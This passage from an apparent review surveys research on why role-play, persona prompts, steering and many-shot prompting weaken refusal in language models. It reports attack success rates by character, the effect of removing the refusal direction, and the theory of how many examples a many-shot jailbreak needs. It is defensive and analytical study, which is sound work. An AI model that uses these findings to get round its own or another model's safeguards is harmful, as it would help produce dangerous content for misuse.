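Finally, the researchers checked whether the trait or the wording was responsible. They had GPT-4o paraphrase the personality prompts and tested ten paraphrases per trait on Llama-2-13B with LAA. The traits ranked in the same order as before, and differences between them accounted for about 74% of the variance, so the content of the description matters. But the original agreeable prompt lowered the success rate from 14% to 6%, while its paraphrases averaged 18%, which shows that testing a single wording isn't enough to establish that a character makes a model safer.

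### Distance from the Assistant

If even a conscientious character can raise attack success, leaving the Assistant character might be risky whichever character replaces it. Lu and colleagues examined this with two-turn conversations. In the first turn, they assigned the model one of their 275 roles, asked it one of ten unrelated questions, and measured where its reply fell along the Assistant Axis. In the second, they asked a harmful question. They tested each of the 2,750 openings with the same 440 harmful questions, one per conversation, so that they could compute a rate of harmful answers for each opening.

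Openings further from the Assistant tended to have higher rates, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. A straight-line relationship with distance therefore accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variation in rates (the square of the correlation). Not much of the rest can be chance, because each rate is an average over 440 questions. Most of it probably comes from which character the model was playing.

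The angel and the demon described earlier, for example, are almost equally far from the Assistant but differ in how harmful their answers are. But harmful answers were very rare at the Assistant's end of the axis. Lu and colleagues conclude that moving away from the Assistant makes harmful traits possible. This fits the results better than the claim that distance itself causes the harm.

The correlation doesn't establish that distance from the Assistant causes harmful answers. The role prompt came before both replies, so it could have produced the distance and the harmful answers separately. Activation capping, which limits how far the model can move from the Assistant, tests this more directly.

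These findings are compatible with those of Park and colleagues, though the two seem to conflict. A data analyst is a role close to the Assistant, so Lu and colleagues would predict few harmful answers from it. But Lu and colleagues asked their harmful questions plainly, with no optimised text. A character that gives few harmful answers to plain questions can still make a model more vulnerable to another kind of attack.

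### Which characters are dangerous across models

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) included some much nastier characters in *Persona Non Grata*. They built 25 characters from combinations of Big Five traits. Ten have one extreme trait, ten have several, four are based on Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and a mixture of these, and one is a neutral assistant for comparison. Four open models of 8 to 27 billion parameters played each character while responding to about 380 harmful requests from public benchmarks. The researchers added no separate attack. Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifier labelled each response safe or unsafe.

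The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for some of the characters. The last column is for a character assigned by steering instead of by a prompt.

| Character | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama-3.1-8B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral assistant | 3.3 | 10.7 | 2.8 | 4.3 | – |
| Agreeable | 2.7 | 7.0 | 10.2 | 10.3 | 72.3 |
| Conscientious and agreeable | 3.7 | 12.3 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 81.8 |
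| Neurotic | 31.3 | 23.0 | 31.8 | 33.8 | 8.7 |
| Low conscientiousness | 41.4 | 42.0 | 35.2 | 47.0 | 29.5 |
| Psychopathic | 27.6 | 53.3 | 38.3 | 48.3 | 66.7 |
| Average of the 24 characters | 17.3 | 31.6 | 25.2 | 28.9 | 61.8 |

When a prompt assigned the character, broadly the same characters were dangerous across models. The rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.96, with the highest between the two sizes of Qwen3.5. All four models gave many unsafe answers when playing careless and callous characters and few when playing kind, orderly ones.

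Models that reason before answering still gave unsafe answers when assigned a character. Li and colleagues also tested ten of the characters on two 32B reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B. With a character in the system prompt, the models gave unsafe answers 21.5% and 23.3% of the time, respectively, and the dangerous characters were largely the same ones.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Park and colleagues, who found no harmful answers without an attack. Both teams tested Llama-3.1-8B with a highly neurotic character, but Li and colleagues got 31% and Park and colleagues got 0%. Differences in the requests and the judges probably explain most of the gap. Li and colleagues included medical, financial and misinformation requests, for which harmful answers are harder to tell from acceptable ones, and they counted any answer their judge called unsafe.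 Park and colleagues counted an answer only if it got full marks for being harmful and comprehensive.

Much of the stability in the rankings probably comes from the contrast between callous or careless characters and kind ones. Park and colleagues tested no callous or careless characters, so their finding that no trait is always dangerous need not conflict with the stable rankings. An optimised attack can also change the order. The conscientious character is one of the safer ones when the user asks directly, but it raised LAA to 58%.

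A list of traits doesn't fully determine how dangerous a character is. Li and colleagues gave their Machiavellian and narcissistic characters the same trait profile and changed only the description. The narcissist was more dangerous on Llama-3.1-8B (35.0% against 23.5%), but the Machiavellian was more dangerous on Gemma-3-27B (51.3% against 39.9%).

A character called "calm authority" is even harder to explain. Its listed profile is conscientious, agreeable and low in neuroticism. None of these traits gave more than 20% on Gemma by itself, but together they gave 47.8%. If this is right, testing traits one at a time would miss some dangerous characters, and a model with a wide range would have more such combinations for an attacker to find. However, two other characters with different listed profiles have identical steering results on all four models, so the listed profiles may not all match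 what the researchers ran.

Attacks succeeded less often when Li and colleagues added five examples of the character handling harmless conversations. The average rate fell from 31.6% to 2.8% on Gemma and from 17.3% to 5.9% on Llama, but only by a few points on the Qwen models. Some of the drop may come from the harmless examples rather than the character, since neutral examples with no character also slightly lowered Llama's baseline.

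### When steering replaces the prompt

For the steering experiments, Li and colleagues computed an activation direction for each trait from 200 pairs of sentences. In each pair, one sentence showed the high end of the trait and the other showed the low end. For a character with several traits, they added the directions.

The safety ranking of the characters changed completely on Llama-3.1-8B. The conscientious and agreeable character went from one of the safest to the most dangerous, at 81.8%, while the neurotic one became the safest. Steering had much weaker effects on the other three models, averaging between 3.5% and 10.8%. On Gemma, the choice of character barely mattered, with every steered character between 9.5% and 11.7%.

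One supplementary figure in the paper appears to contradict this account. It gives a rank correlation of 0.70 between Llama and Gemma under steering, which would mean that the characters ranked similarly on both models. The published rates for the individual characters give a correlation of only about 0.24, which fits the paper's main claim that the ranking did not carry over between models.

Steering too hard doesn't fully explain the reversal on Llama. At the strength Li and colleagues used, the steered model showed the traits in harmless conversations about as strongly as the prompted model did. When they cut the strength to a quarter, the average rate fell to 11.3%, but the order of the five characters they retested was still nearly the reverse of the order under prompting. They suggest that Llama's direction for conscientiousness happens to point partly away from refusal. But they didn't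 steer along random directions of the same size, so it is unclear how much of Llama's 61.8% average is due to personality.

An ordinary chatbot user can't steer a model's activations, so these results are weak evidence about role-play jailbreaks in practice. They do help explain the rankings under prompting. The models seem to have learned similar ideas of what a careless or callous person would do, probably because they were trained on similar text, but the link between a trait's activation direction and the tendency to refuse differs between models.

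### One well-chosen character or many

In the prompting tests by Li and colleagues, one suitable villain gave an attacker most of the benefit of having 24 characters to choose from. The average character got unsafe answers 25.8% of the time across the four models. Using the psychopathic character on every model raised this to 41.9%, and choosing the best of the 24 characters for each model separately added only about four points more, for a rate of 46.2%.

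With ordinary characters and an optimised attack, being able to choose the character helps the attacker more. In the tests by Park and colleagues, the average success rate across the five characters was 38.2%, and choosing the best one for each model and attack raises it to 46.0%. No single character did well everywhere, so the attacker would have to find the right one by trial and error. The 46.0% is also somewhat too high, because the best characters were chosen and tested on the same 50 requests, and some of them would do worse on new ones.

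An attacker can also try several characters on the same request, and only one has to work. Park and colleagues examined this for LAA on Llama-2-7B, using their 520 requests. Only 12% of the requests for malicious software failed under all six conditions. The share was 60% for child endangerment and 67% for terrorist content, but those categories had only 10 and 12 requests.

The best single character succeeded on 54% of all 520 requests. If it did about as well on malicious software as on the rest, the other characters must have succeeded on many of the requests where it failed. This is some evidence that the number of available characters matters, even when they are all ordinary people.

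An attacker who tries several characters may succeed more often just because they make more attempts. With random sampling, a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time, even with the same character or none. Testing whether the variety of characters matters requires comparing five characters tried once each with one character tried five times, and none of these studies reports that comparison.

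These studies also don't cover the models that most people now use. GPT-4 and Claude 2 are three years old, and the others tested are open models with at most 70 billion parameters, many under 15 billion. Success rates may well be much lower on the leading commercial models of 2026. The ranking of characters by how dangerous they are seems more likely to carry over, because it held across three model families and any model trained on a wide range of text will learn what a villain is like.

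## Why does role-play weaken refusal?

Researchers have three main explanations for why a model playing a role answers requests that it refuses as the Assistant. The first is that the model predicts what its new character would say, and that character would comply. The second is competing objectives. Developers train models both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an instruction to stay in role conflicts with refusing. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) traces this idea to a 2023 paper by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt on why safety training fails. The third is framing, where a fictional scene or a required output format stops the model from refusing even though it is still answering as the Assistant.

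If a change of character is responsible, the description of the character should cause most of the drop in refusal, and villains should lower refusal more than decent people do. If framing is responsible, the attack should still work with the character deleted from the prompt. If competing objectives are responsible, stricter instructions about how to answer should lower refusal, whoever the speaker is. The range of characters a model can play would matter directly only if a change of character is responsible.

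### The refusal direction

Testing these explanations requires some way to see refusal inside the model. Much of this work builds on Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the activations at the template tokens, the fixed markers that separate the end of the user's instruction from the start of the answer. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

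r = (average activation on harmful instructions) − (average activation on harmless instructions)

Arditi and colleagues computed a version of r at each layer and token position and kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions.

Adding r to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked about the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous. The opposite test removes the part of every activation x that lies along r̂, which is r scaled to length 1:

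x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

For example, if x is (5, 2) and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8), then x's position along r̂ is 4.6. Subtracting 4.6 times r̂ from x leaves (2.24, −1.68), whose position along r̂ is zero. After this removal, models that had refused nearly every harmful instruction largely stopped refusing.

Describing refusal as a single direction is still a simplification. Arditi and colleagues also made the removal permanent by editing the models' weights. The edited Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of one benchmark's requests without a system prompt, but to only 22.6% with its default one. For the 70B version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. So these models could often still refuse without the direction when the system prompt encouraged it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals and finds that they have distinct directions with a large shared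 component. Removing a direction built from all 11 sets suppressed refusal broadly.

The direction also mixes harmfulness with refusal, because the model refuses the harmful instructions used to find it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) finds that activations at the end of the instruction cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, while activations at the template tokens after it cluster by whether the model refuses. Removing those template tokens lowered Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on harmful instructions from 96% to 59%. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it.

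### Taking a role-play prompt apart

Chowdhury and colleagues looked for this gap between harm and refusal in role-play jailbreaks. They wrote four role-play prompts, which they call wrappers because each surrounds the harmful request. The characters are all professionals with an apparent reason to discuss a threat, not villains. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B on requests from two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench.

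Each harmful request has a benign counterpart with the same topic, grammatical form and type of output, but without the harmful goal. Role-play changes a model's activations in many ways unrelated to harm. Comparing the activations for the two requests inside the same role-play prompt should cancel out most of those changes.

The models refused between 41% and 99% of the harmful requests without role-play, depending on the model and benchmark, and between 0% and 10% with it, averaged over the four wrappers. Role-play may not explain the whole drop, because for every model but Gemma, the plain requests also had a short system message that the role-play requests lacked. The next experiment kept the system message the same throughout.

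In that experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues split each wrapper into three components. The persona comes before the request and says who should answer and in what capacity. The scenario places the request in a situation. The suffix comes last and contains the task, the rules and the output instructions. They tested all eight combinations on 257 AdvBench and 200 HarmBench requests, and automated judges labelled each answer as a refusal, harmful compliance or something else, such as safe discussion. These are the average percentages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5:

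| Components present | Harmful answers | Refusals | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 78.0 | 8.1 |
| Persona | 17.7 | 73.3 | 9.0 |
| Scenario | 19.3 | 64.0 | 16.7 |
| Suffix | 26.4 | 64.6 | 9.0 |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5 | 23.6 | 25.8 |
| Persona and suffix | 50.9 | 40.3 | 8.8 |
| Scenario and suffix | 65.8 | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| All three | 80.2 | 4.4 | 15.4 |

The effect of a component depends heavily on which others are present. This table gives the increase in harmful answers, in percentage points, from adding each one:

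| Component added | To the plain request | To persona | To scenario | To suffix | To both others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | +3.7 | – | +31.2 | +24.5 | +14.4 |
| Scenario | +5.4 | +32.9 | – | +39.4 | +29.3 |
| Suffix | +12.5 | +33.3 | +46.5 | – | +29.7 |

The full wrapper gets harmful answers 80.2% of the time, compared with the 35.5% expected if the three components' separate effects on a plain request added up. One way to divide the wrapper's 66-point increase among the components is to average each one's effect over the six possible orders of adding them. This attributes 15 points to the persona, 24 to the scenario and 27 to the suffix.

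The components also have somewhat different effects. Combining persona and scenario lowers refusal as much as combining scenario and suffix, but it produces fewer harmful answers (50.5% against 65.8%). Some of the suffix's effect must therefore come from turning vague or safe answers into usable ones, rather than from reducing refusal.

The size of the interactions is uncertain because the judges marked 9,302 of 58,496 answers as doubtful. Across all four models, with no persona, adding the scenario raised harmful answers by 35 points more when the suffix was present than when it was absent. If all the doubtful labels and all the "other" labels were wrong in the least favourable way, the true figure could be −10. Even under this extreme assumption, adding the scenario to the suffix, or the suffix to the scenario, would still raise harmful answers.

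These results count against the simplest version of the change-of-character explanation. Telling the model it is somebody else adds only 3.7 points by itself, while the scenario and suffix get harmful answers 65.8% of the time with no assigned character. But context can also imply a character. A scenario and a set of rules for writing a report suggest that some kind of report writer is speaking, even if the prompt doesn't mention one. The model might also need a scene before it adopts the persona, which would explain why the persona adds 31 points when combined with the scenario.

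We also can't learn much about villains from four respectable professionals. Li and colleagues got unsafe answers from four models with a psychopathic character, without adding a scene or attack. A change of character is a more natural explanation in that case, because a psychopath, unlike a professional, has an obvious reason to give harmful help.

### The sign of harm fades before the answer begins

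To find out what happens inside the model, Chowdhury and colleagues measured the difference between the average activations for harmful and benign requests. They measured it at the tokens of the request and again at the template tokens that open the model's answer. At each place, they compared the difference under role-play, δ, with the difference for plain requests, r:

score = (δ · r) / (r · r)

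A score of 1 means that harmful and benign requests differ as much as usual along the usual direction, and a score of 0 means that they no longer differ along it. The researchers call the score at the request "harmfulness retention" and the score at the start of the answer "refusal transfer".

Suppose the plain difference is (3, 4). If role-play changes it to (2, 3.5), the score is (6 + 14) / 25 = 0.8. If role-play changes it to (0.9, 0.2), the score is (2.7 + 0.8) / 25 = 0.14. Llama's scores are about 0.8 at the request and 0.14 at the start of the answer. The table shows each model's average scores on AdvBench over the last quarter of its layers. It covers only requests that the model refused without role-play. "Kept" means the model still refused the request with role-play, and "lost" means it no longer did.

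| Model | At the request, refusal lost | At the answer's start, refusal lost | At the answer's start, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 | 0.07 | – |

(Qwen3 has no figure in the last column because it stopped refusing altogether under role-play.)

The model's internal sign of harm is still mostly there when it reads the request but very weak by the time the answer begins. Chowdhury and colleagues call this safety-relay attenuation, where the safety relay is the proposed link from the sign of harm to the decision to refuse. The same pattern appears on HarmBench, in Llama 3.1 70B, and in Qwen3 with reasoning switched on. Llama gave harmful answers to only 34% of requests under the one wrapper the researchers tried, while Qwen3 gave them to about 90%.

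The high scores at the request are weaker evidence than they look. Part of this result follows from how language models work. A token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a suffix after the request can't affect the activations at the request. Harmful and benign requests also contain different words, so their activations would differ somewhat even in a model with no concept of harm.

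The comparison at the start of the answer is more informative, because scores there are lower when the model stops refusing than when it still refuses. The model still refused only a few requests under some wrappers, but the gap remained when Chowdhury and colleagues excluded the smallest groups and used one common reference for both outcomes. The sign of harm was weak in both cases, with scores of only 0.26 to 0.30 when the model still refused. A weaker sign of harm makes refusal less likely but doesn't guarantee that the model will stop refusing.

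### Putting the sign of harm back

Chowdhury and colleagues tried to reverse the fading to test whether it causes the loss of refusal or is only correlated with it. At the start of the answer, the model's activations differ between harmful and benign requests, and this difference is weaker under role-play. In their repair test, they subtracted the role-play difference from the one for plain requests, then added a multiple of the result to the model's activations at the start of the answer, without changing the prompt.

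At the best settings, repair restored refusal to 100% in Llama under every wrapper. Refusal reached 76% to 100% in Gemma and 71% to 100% in Qwen2.5, depending on the wrapper and benchmark. Results for Qwen3 varied widely. On AdvBench, its refusal rate rose by 99 points or more under two wrappers but by only 0.2 points under another.

These figures are optimistic because the researchers built and tested the correction on the same requests and picked the best layer and strength for each case. A more basic problem is that the test doesn't show whether a corrected model has regained any ability to tell harmful requests from benign ones. It may just be refusing more, since adding a refusal direction can make a model refuse even to discuss yoga.

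A later experiment suggests that this is often what happens. Chowdhury and colleagues computed how each component shifts the average activation at the start of the answer, then steered the model the opposite way on 258 AdvBench requests kept out of that calculation. Most of the requests had featured in the team's earlier analyses, at least for Llama. The numbers are changes in harmful answers, in percentage points, averaged over two wrappers and two layers:

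| Component whose effect was reversed | Llama | Gemma | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario, with suffix present | −54.5 | −71.7 | −36.5 | −13.2 |
| Suffix, with scenario present | −29.4 | −33.1 | −10.9 | −35.0 |
| Persona, with both present | −3.7 | −16.1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

Reversing the scenario's effect also raised the refusal rate on benign requests by 33.5 percentage points for Llama and 87.4 for Gemma. Much of the apparent gain in safety therefore came from refusing harmful and harmless requests alike.

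A narrower edit avoided this. In Llama, the researchers edited just three attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. At the start of the answer, they replaced these heads' outputs with those from the same request without the scenario. Harmful answers fell by 56 points under one wrapper, while refusals of benign requests rose by only 0.4 points. This is the best evidence in the study that role-play text weakens refusal through specific computations at the start of the answer. It doesn't show that the edit is a practical defence, because the model gave useful answers to only 14% of the benign requests even before the edit.

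### Position on a refusal-related axis

Park and colleagues, whose personality prompts made a fixed attack more or less successful, also examined the model's activations. They ran the LAA attack on Llama 2 13B with 50 requests under six conditions (no character and the five personalities), for 300 cases in total. They recorded the activation at the last token before the answer in each case, then trained a linear classifier on these activations to predict whether the attack would succeed. Their refusal-related axis is the direction along which the classifier separates successes from failures.

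The classifier had a 0.971 to 0.976 chance of ranking a random successful attack above a random failed one, where guessing would give 0.5. Each character's average position on the axis also correlated at 0.94 with its attack success rate. This correlation adds less than it seems to, because it covers only six conditions and because any classifier that predicts individual successes this well will tend to place riskier characters further along the axis.

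A harder test used Park and colleagues' 15 everyday role prompts. The classifier trained on personalities still scored 0.890 on these prompts, but the correlation with the roles' attack success rates fell to 0.61, so some of what it had learned was probably specific to the personality prompts.

Park and colleagues show that ordinary characters with no inclination to do harm can change how close the model is to refusing before it starts writing, though they don't claim that position on the axis causes the attack to succeed. This result fits framing at least as well as a change of character, since a conscientious person wouldn't want to help a criminal.

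### Losing refusal without a new character

The clearest evidence that framing can weaken refusal comes from prompts with no character. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B questions from a public multiple-choice set on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked each question twice, once with lettered options and once as a free-answer question.

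Both models almost never refused questions in multiple-choice form, even those that Llama refused more than half the time in free-answer form. They were also about as accurate on those questions as on the ones they never refused. We therefore can't reliably predict whether a model will explain an answer when asked openly from whether it chooses the right letter.

To see when this happens, Epifantsev and colleagues estimated which token each layer of the model was about to predict. When the model could answer freely, the probability of an opening refusal word rose gradually from around layer 11. With multiple choice, Llama settled on a letter between layers 15 and 18, and the probability of a refusal word stayed near zero at every layer. Llama's activations also pointed only about a third as strongly along the refusal direction when often-refused questions were multiple-choice, close to the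 level for benign requests.

The researchers then disabled the ten attention heads in Llama that contributed most to choosing a letter. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of the refusal word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. In Qwen, disabling the heads that contributed most had a weaker effect than in Llama. Choosing a letter therefore seems to compete with refusing, but a rise to 0.05 leaves most of the loss of refusal unexplained.

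It was the instruction to answer with a single letter that suppressed refusal, not the list of options. The output instructions in a role-play suffix could plausibly do something similar, although most role-play doesn't ask for a single letter, and a letter is much less useful to an attacker than a set of instructions.

Chowdhury and colleagues report a small result that is closer to role-play. They compared scenarios where Llama had to carry out an activity with scenarios where it had to analyse the same activity. On a panel of 32 requests, Llama refused every time when the task was to act, and gave harmful answers 53% to 81% of the time when the task was to analyse. The prompts contained no persona, so an assigned character can't explain the difference. However, the suffix still mentioned a simulation, and swapping internal outputs between different analysis wordings also changed the results,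 so the exact wording matters as well as the task.

The effect of competing objectives is harder to isolate. The suffix had the largest average effect of the three components, as we would expect if objectives compete, but it combines rules about obedience with a task and an output format. The multiple-choice result is evidence both that objectives compete inside the model and, equally, that format matters. These two explanations may describe the same process, if format instructions weaken refusal because following them competes with refusing.

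Adding pressure to comply doesn't seem to be enough to weaken refusal. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) put 100 statements telling the model to fulfil requests before each harmful one, and this had almost no effect on Llama 2 13B. If refusal depended only on how strongly the model was pushed to comply, that many instructions should have weakened it. Role-play must do something that instructions alone don't, perhaps by making a harmful answer look like the normal way to continue.

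### Who the model thinks is asking

Ghandeharioun and colleagues mainly tested whether Llama 2 13B would answer more harmful requests if it took the user to be altruistic or law-abiding, and fewer if it took them to be selfish or criminal. Llama refused all the original requests, so they had another model reword them to sound less blatant. Llama then answered, or at least showed willingness to answer, 39% of the reworded requests.

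Having the user describe their own good qualities mostly failed to get more answers. Only the "curious" user clearly got more, and the descriptions also made the model refuse harmless requests more often. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had more success steering the model's activations away from a direction for "the user is selfish", which raised the response rate from 39% to about 52%. Steering directly away from refusal raised it to only about 42%.

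That comparison doesn't show that the user's identity matters more than refusal itself. The refusal direction it tested came from yes-or-no questions about declining to answer, and was far less effective than the one Arditi and colleagues got from harmful and harmless requests. The tested direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the direction for a selfish user, so the two interventions overlapped heavily. The judging was noisy too, since human raters agreed only moderately about which answers were harmful.

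After Ghandeharioun and colleagues steered the model away from "selfish", it interpreted the requests more innocently. They tested this by inserting its activations into a new prompt that asked it to describe the user's motives. It described one request for misinformation, for example, as a thought experiment to make readers more critical. In this case the model may still be playing the Assistant, and comply because it attributes better motives to the user.

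This complicates the role-play results, because a prompt that tells the model to act as a security professional also suggests that the user has a professional reason to ask. That suggestion could explain some of the persona's effect in the wrappers, but it probably isn't the main cause. A more charitable reading of the request should weaken the sign of harm at the request itself, but Chowdhury and colleagues found that most of that sign remained.

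### Telling a change of character from a bypass

The evidence so far suggests that framing explains why refusal weakens when a prompt asks the model to play a respectable professional, while a change of character remains the better explanation when it asks for a villain. However, none of these experiments measured which character the model was playing, so they can't rule out that a scenario or an output format also changes the character.

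Researchers could check this by asking harmless questions inside the same wrapper. A model that has become someone else should also describe itself differently and, if the new character is callous, answer everyday moral questions more callously. If only refusal has failed, its answers should stay close to the Assistant's. Researchers could also record the model's position along the Assistant Axis at the start of each answer where they measure the sign of harm. Harmful answers from a model still at the Assistant's end of the axis would suggest that the wrapper had bypassed refusal without changing the character.

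Researchers could also test the effect of the characters more fairly by repeating the eight-way experiment with a decent character, a malicious one and a neutral passage of the same length in place of the persona. If all three increase harmful answers equally, the effect comes from the extra text rather than the character. If only the malicious character increases them, the effect comes from its values.

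The repair test could also distinguish between the two explanations with little extra work. Chowdhury and colleagues scored whether the repaired model refused, but not which character it was playing when it did. If it refused while still speaking as the assigned professional, refusal would have returned without the Assistant. If it went back to calling itself an AI, the repair might have worked by bringing the Assistant back.

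## Does many-shot prompting work by changing the character?

In many-shot prompting, the attacker writes a long fake conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, adds a new harmful question at the end, and sends it all as a single message. The prompt doesn't need a villain, a scene or an instruction to play a part. If the model answers, there are at least two possible explanations. It may have inferred from the examples that the assistant is a character who answers harmful questions. Or it may have learned to answer such questions as a task, without any change of character, much as it can learn to translate from a list of word pairs.

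The attack became practical in 2023, when context windows (the amount of text a model can read at once) grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested it on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect, but 256 worked consistently on tasks ranging from insulting the user to producing violent and deceitful content. On yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough to make all five models adopt the harmful behaviour. Anthropic briefed other developers before publication and added mitigations to its own systems, according to its announcement, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024).

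### The power law

Anil and colleagues counted harmful answers, but they also used a finer measure, the negative log-likelihood (NLL). For a harmful question q with a particular harmful answer a, this is

NLL = −log P(a | n examples, q)

averaged over many questions. A lower NLL means that the model is less reluctant. An NLL of 6.9 corresponds to a probability of one in a thousand, and 0.7 to a probability of one half. The measure picks up changes even while harmful answers are still too rare to appear in a sample. It is always high for long answers, because any exact wording is improbable, so it is more useful for comparing numbers of examples than for comparing tasks.

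On every harmful task they tried, Anil and colleagues found that the average NLL followed a power law:

average NLL = C n^(−α) + K

C sets how high the NLL starts, α sets how fast it falls as the number of examples, n, grows, and K is a floor that it can't fall below. If K is zero, then log NLL = log C − α log n, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with intercept log C and slope −α. For example, if K is zero, C is 6.4 and α is 0.5, the NLL halves whenever the number of examples quadruples, from 6.4 with one example to 3.2 with four, 1.6 with 16 and 0.8 with 64.

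A defence that raises only the intercept forces the attacker to use more examples but doesn't stop the attack. In the example, doubling C quadruples the number needed. A defence that brings the slope to zero makes extra examples useless. Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training, whether by supervised fine-tuning or by reinforcement learning, raised the intercept and left the slope roughly unchanged. Training models specifically to respond harmlessly to many-shot attacks of up to ten examples had the same result. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had steeper slopes, so attacks on them needed fewer examples.

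With 205 examples, the attack succeeded 61% of the time on questions about deception. Adding examples of refusals at the start of the prompt lowered this only to 54%, but adding warnings before and after the attack lowered it to 2%.

### A model as a mixture of behaviours

A year earlier, *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) gave a theoretical reason to expect that long prompts could undo safety training. The argument has three premises.

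The first is that a model's distribution over text is a weighted mix of an ill-behaved part, P₋, and a well-behaved part, P₊:

P = w P₋ + (1 − w) P₊

Here w is the weight of the ill-behaved part before any prompt. The premise is easy to satisfy because any distribution can be split this way, for instance by the sources of the training text. The ill-behaved part can combine many characters, in which case w is the sum of their weights.

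The second premise is that the two parts remain distinguishable. Sentences typical of the ill-behaved part must be more probable under it than under the other part, by an average log-ratio of at least β, no matter how much text of the same kind has come before. The third premise is that the ill-behaved part stays ill-behaved whatever the prompt is.

The rest is Bayes' rule. Each sentence shifts weight towards the part that it fits better, and after n sentences from the ill-behaved part, the odds in favour of that part are roughly

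odds = w / (1 − w) × e^(βn)

These odds grow without limit as long as w is above zero, so a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour that safety training has made rare but not removed. The prompt needs a length of about log(1/w) / β, plus a little more if the attacker wants the model to match the ill-behaved part closely. This agrees with the persona selection model, in which post-training moves weight between characters without eliminating any.

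Wolf and colleagues also worked out how some defences change how much an attacker has to write. A fixed safety prompt at the start increases the amount in proportion to the prompt's length. Sampling several answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only the logarithm of the number of answers, divided by β. In a real conversation, the model's refusals count as evidence for the well-behaved part, so the attacker has to write enough to outweigh them. A many-shot attack avoids this because the attacker writes both sides of the conversation.

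The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is hard to test because nobody knows how to extract the two parts from a real model. As a stand-in, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable, then fed text from the copy to the original. From their fit to the theory, they estimated that about three sentences would make the original disagreeable, which was close to the length it actually took. This is reasonable support for the mechanism, but disagreeableness is a much milder behaviour than explaining how to build a weapon.

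### What narrowing would buy

Suppose that each example multiplies the odds of a compliant character by e^0.5, or about 1.65. If that character starts with a weight of one in a thousand, its odds are 1 to 999, and they become even after ln(999) / 0.5 ≈ 14 examples. If it starts at one in a million, the attack needs about 28 examples, so making the character a thousand times rarer only doubles the length of the attack.

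The number of characters matters even less. If a model has 50 compliant characters of equal weight and a developer removes 45 of them, the total weight of compliant characters falls tenfold, and the attacker needs about five more examples. For the model to resist 256 examples at this rate, that weight would have to be below one in 10⁵⁵.

Under this theory, removing every compliant character would stop the attack, because a weight of zero stays zero whatever it is multiplied by. But a developer probably couldn't confirm that the weight was zero, since no practical amount of testing can distinguish zero from one in a trillion.

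Developers could also try to reduce β, so that each example counts for less, but safety training may increase it. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times larger in a safety-trained model than in the version without safety training, though their estimates come from the same kind of stand-in. They conjecture that the training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinctive. If training cut the weight from one in a thousand to one in a million but doubled the effect of each example from 0.5 to 1, the attacker would still need only 14 examples.

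### Does a mixture produce a power law?

A simple mixture of two parts doesn't predict the power law that Anil and colleagues measured. The table compares the two. For the mixture, the ill-behaved part has a starting weight of one in a thousand, as in the example above, and we assume that it always gives the harmful answer and that the well-behaved part never does. The power law is the one given earlier, with C = 6.4, α = 0.5 and K = 0.

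| Examples | NLL, mixture | Chance of harmful answer, mixture | NLL, power law | Chance of harmful answer, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.41 | 0.2% | 6.40 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 4.91 | 0.7% | 3.20 | 4% |
| 16 | 0.29 | 75% | 1.60 | 20% |
| 64 | under 0.01 | over 99% | 0.80 | 45% |

The mixture and the power law start in the same place. The mixture barely moves at first and then switches almost completely within a few examples, while the power law falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

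Averaging could account for some of the difference. If some questions need ten examples and others need 200, the average over all of them will fall gradually even if the model switches suddenly on each one. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) finds a similar effect with repeated jailbreak attempts, where exponential curves for single requests average into a power law.

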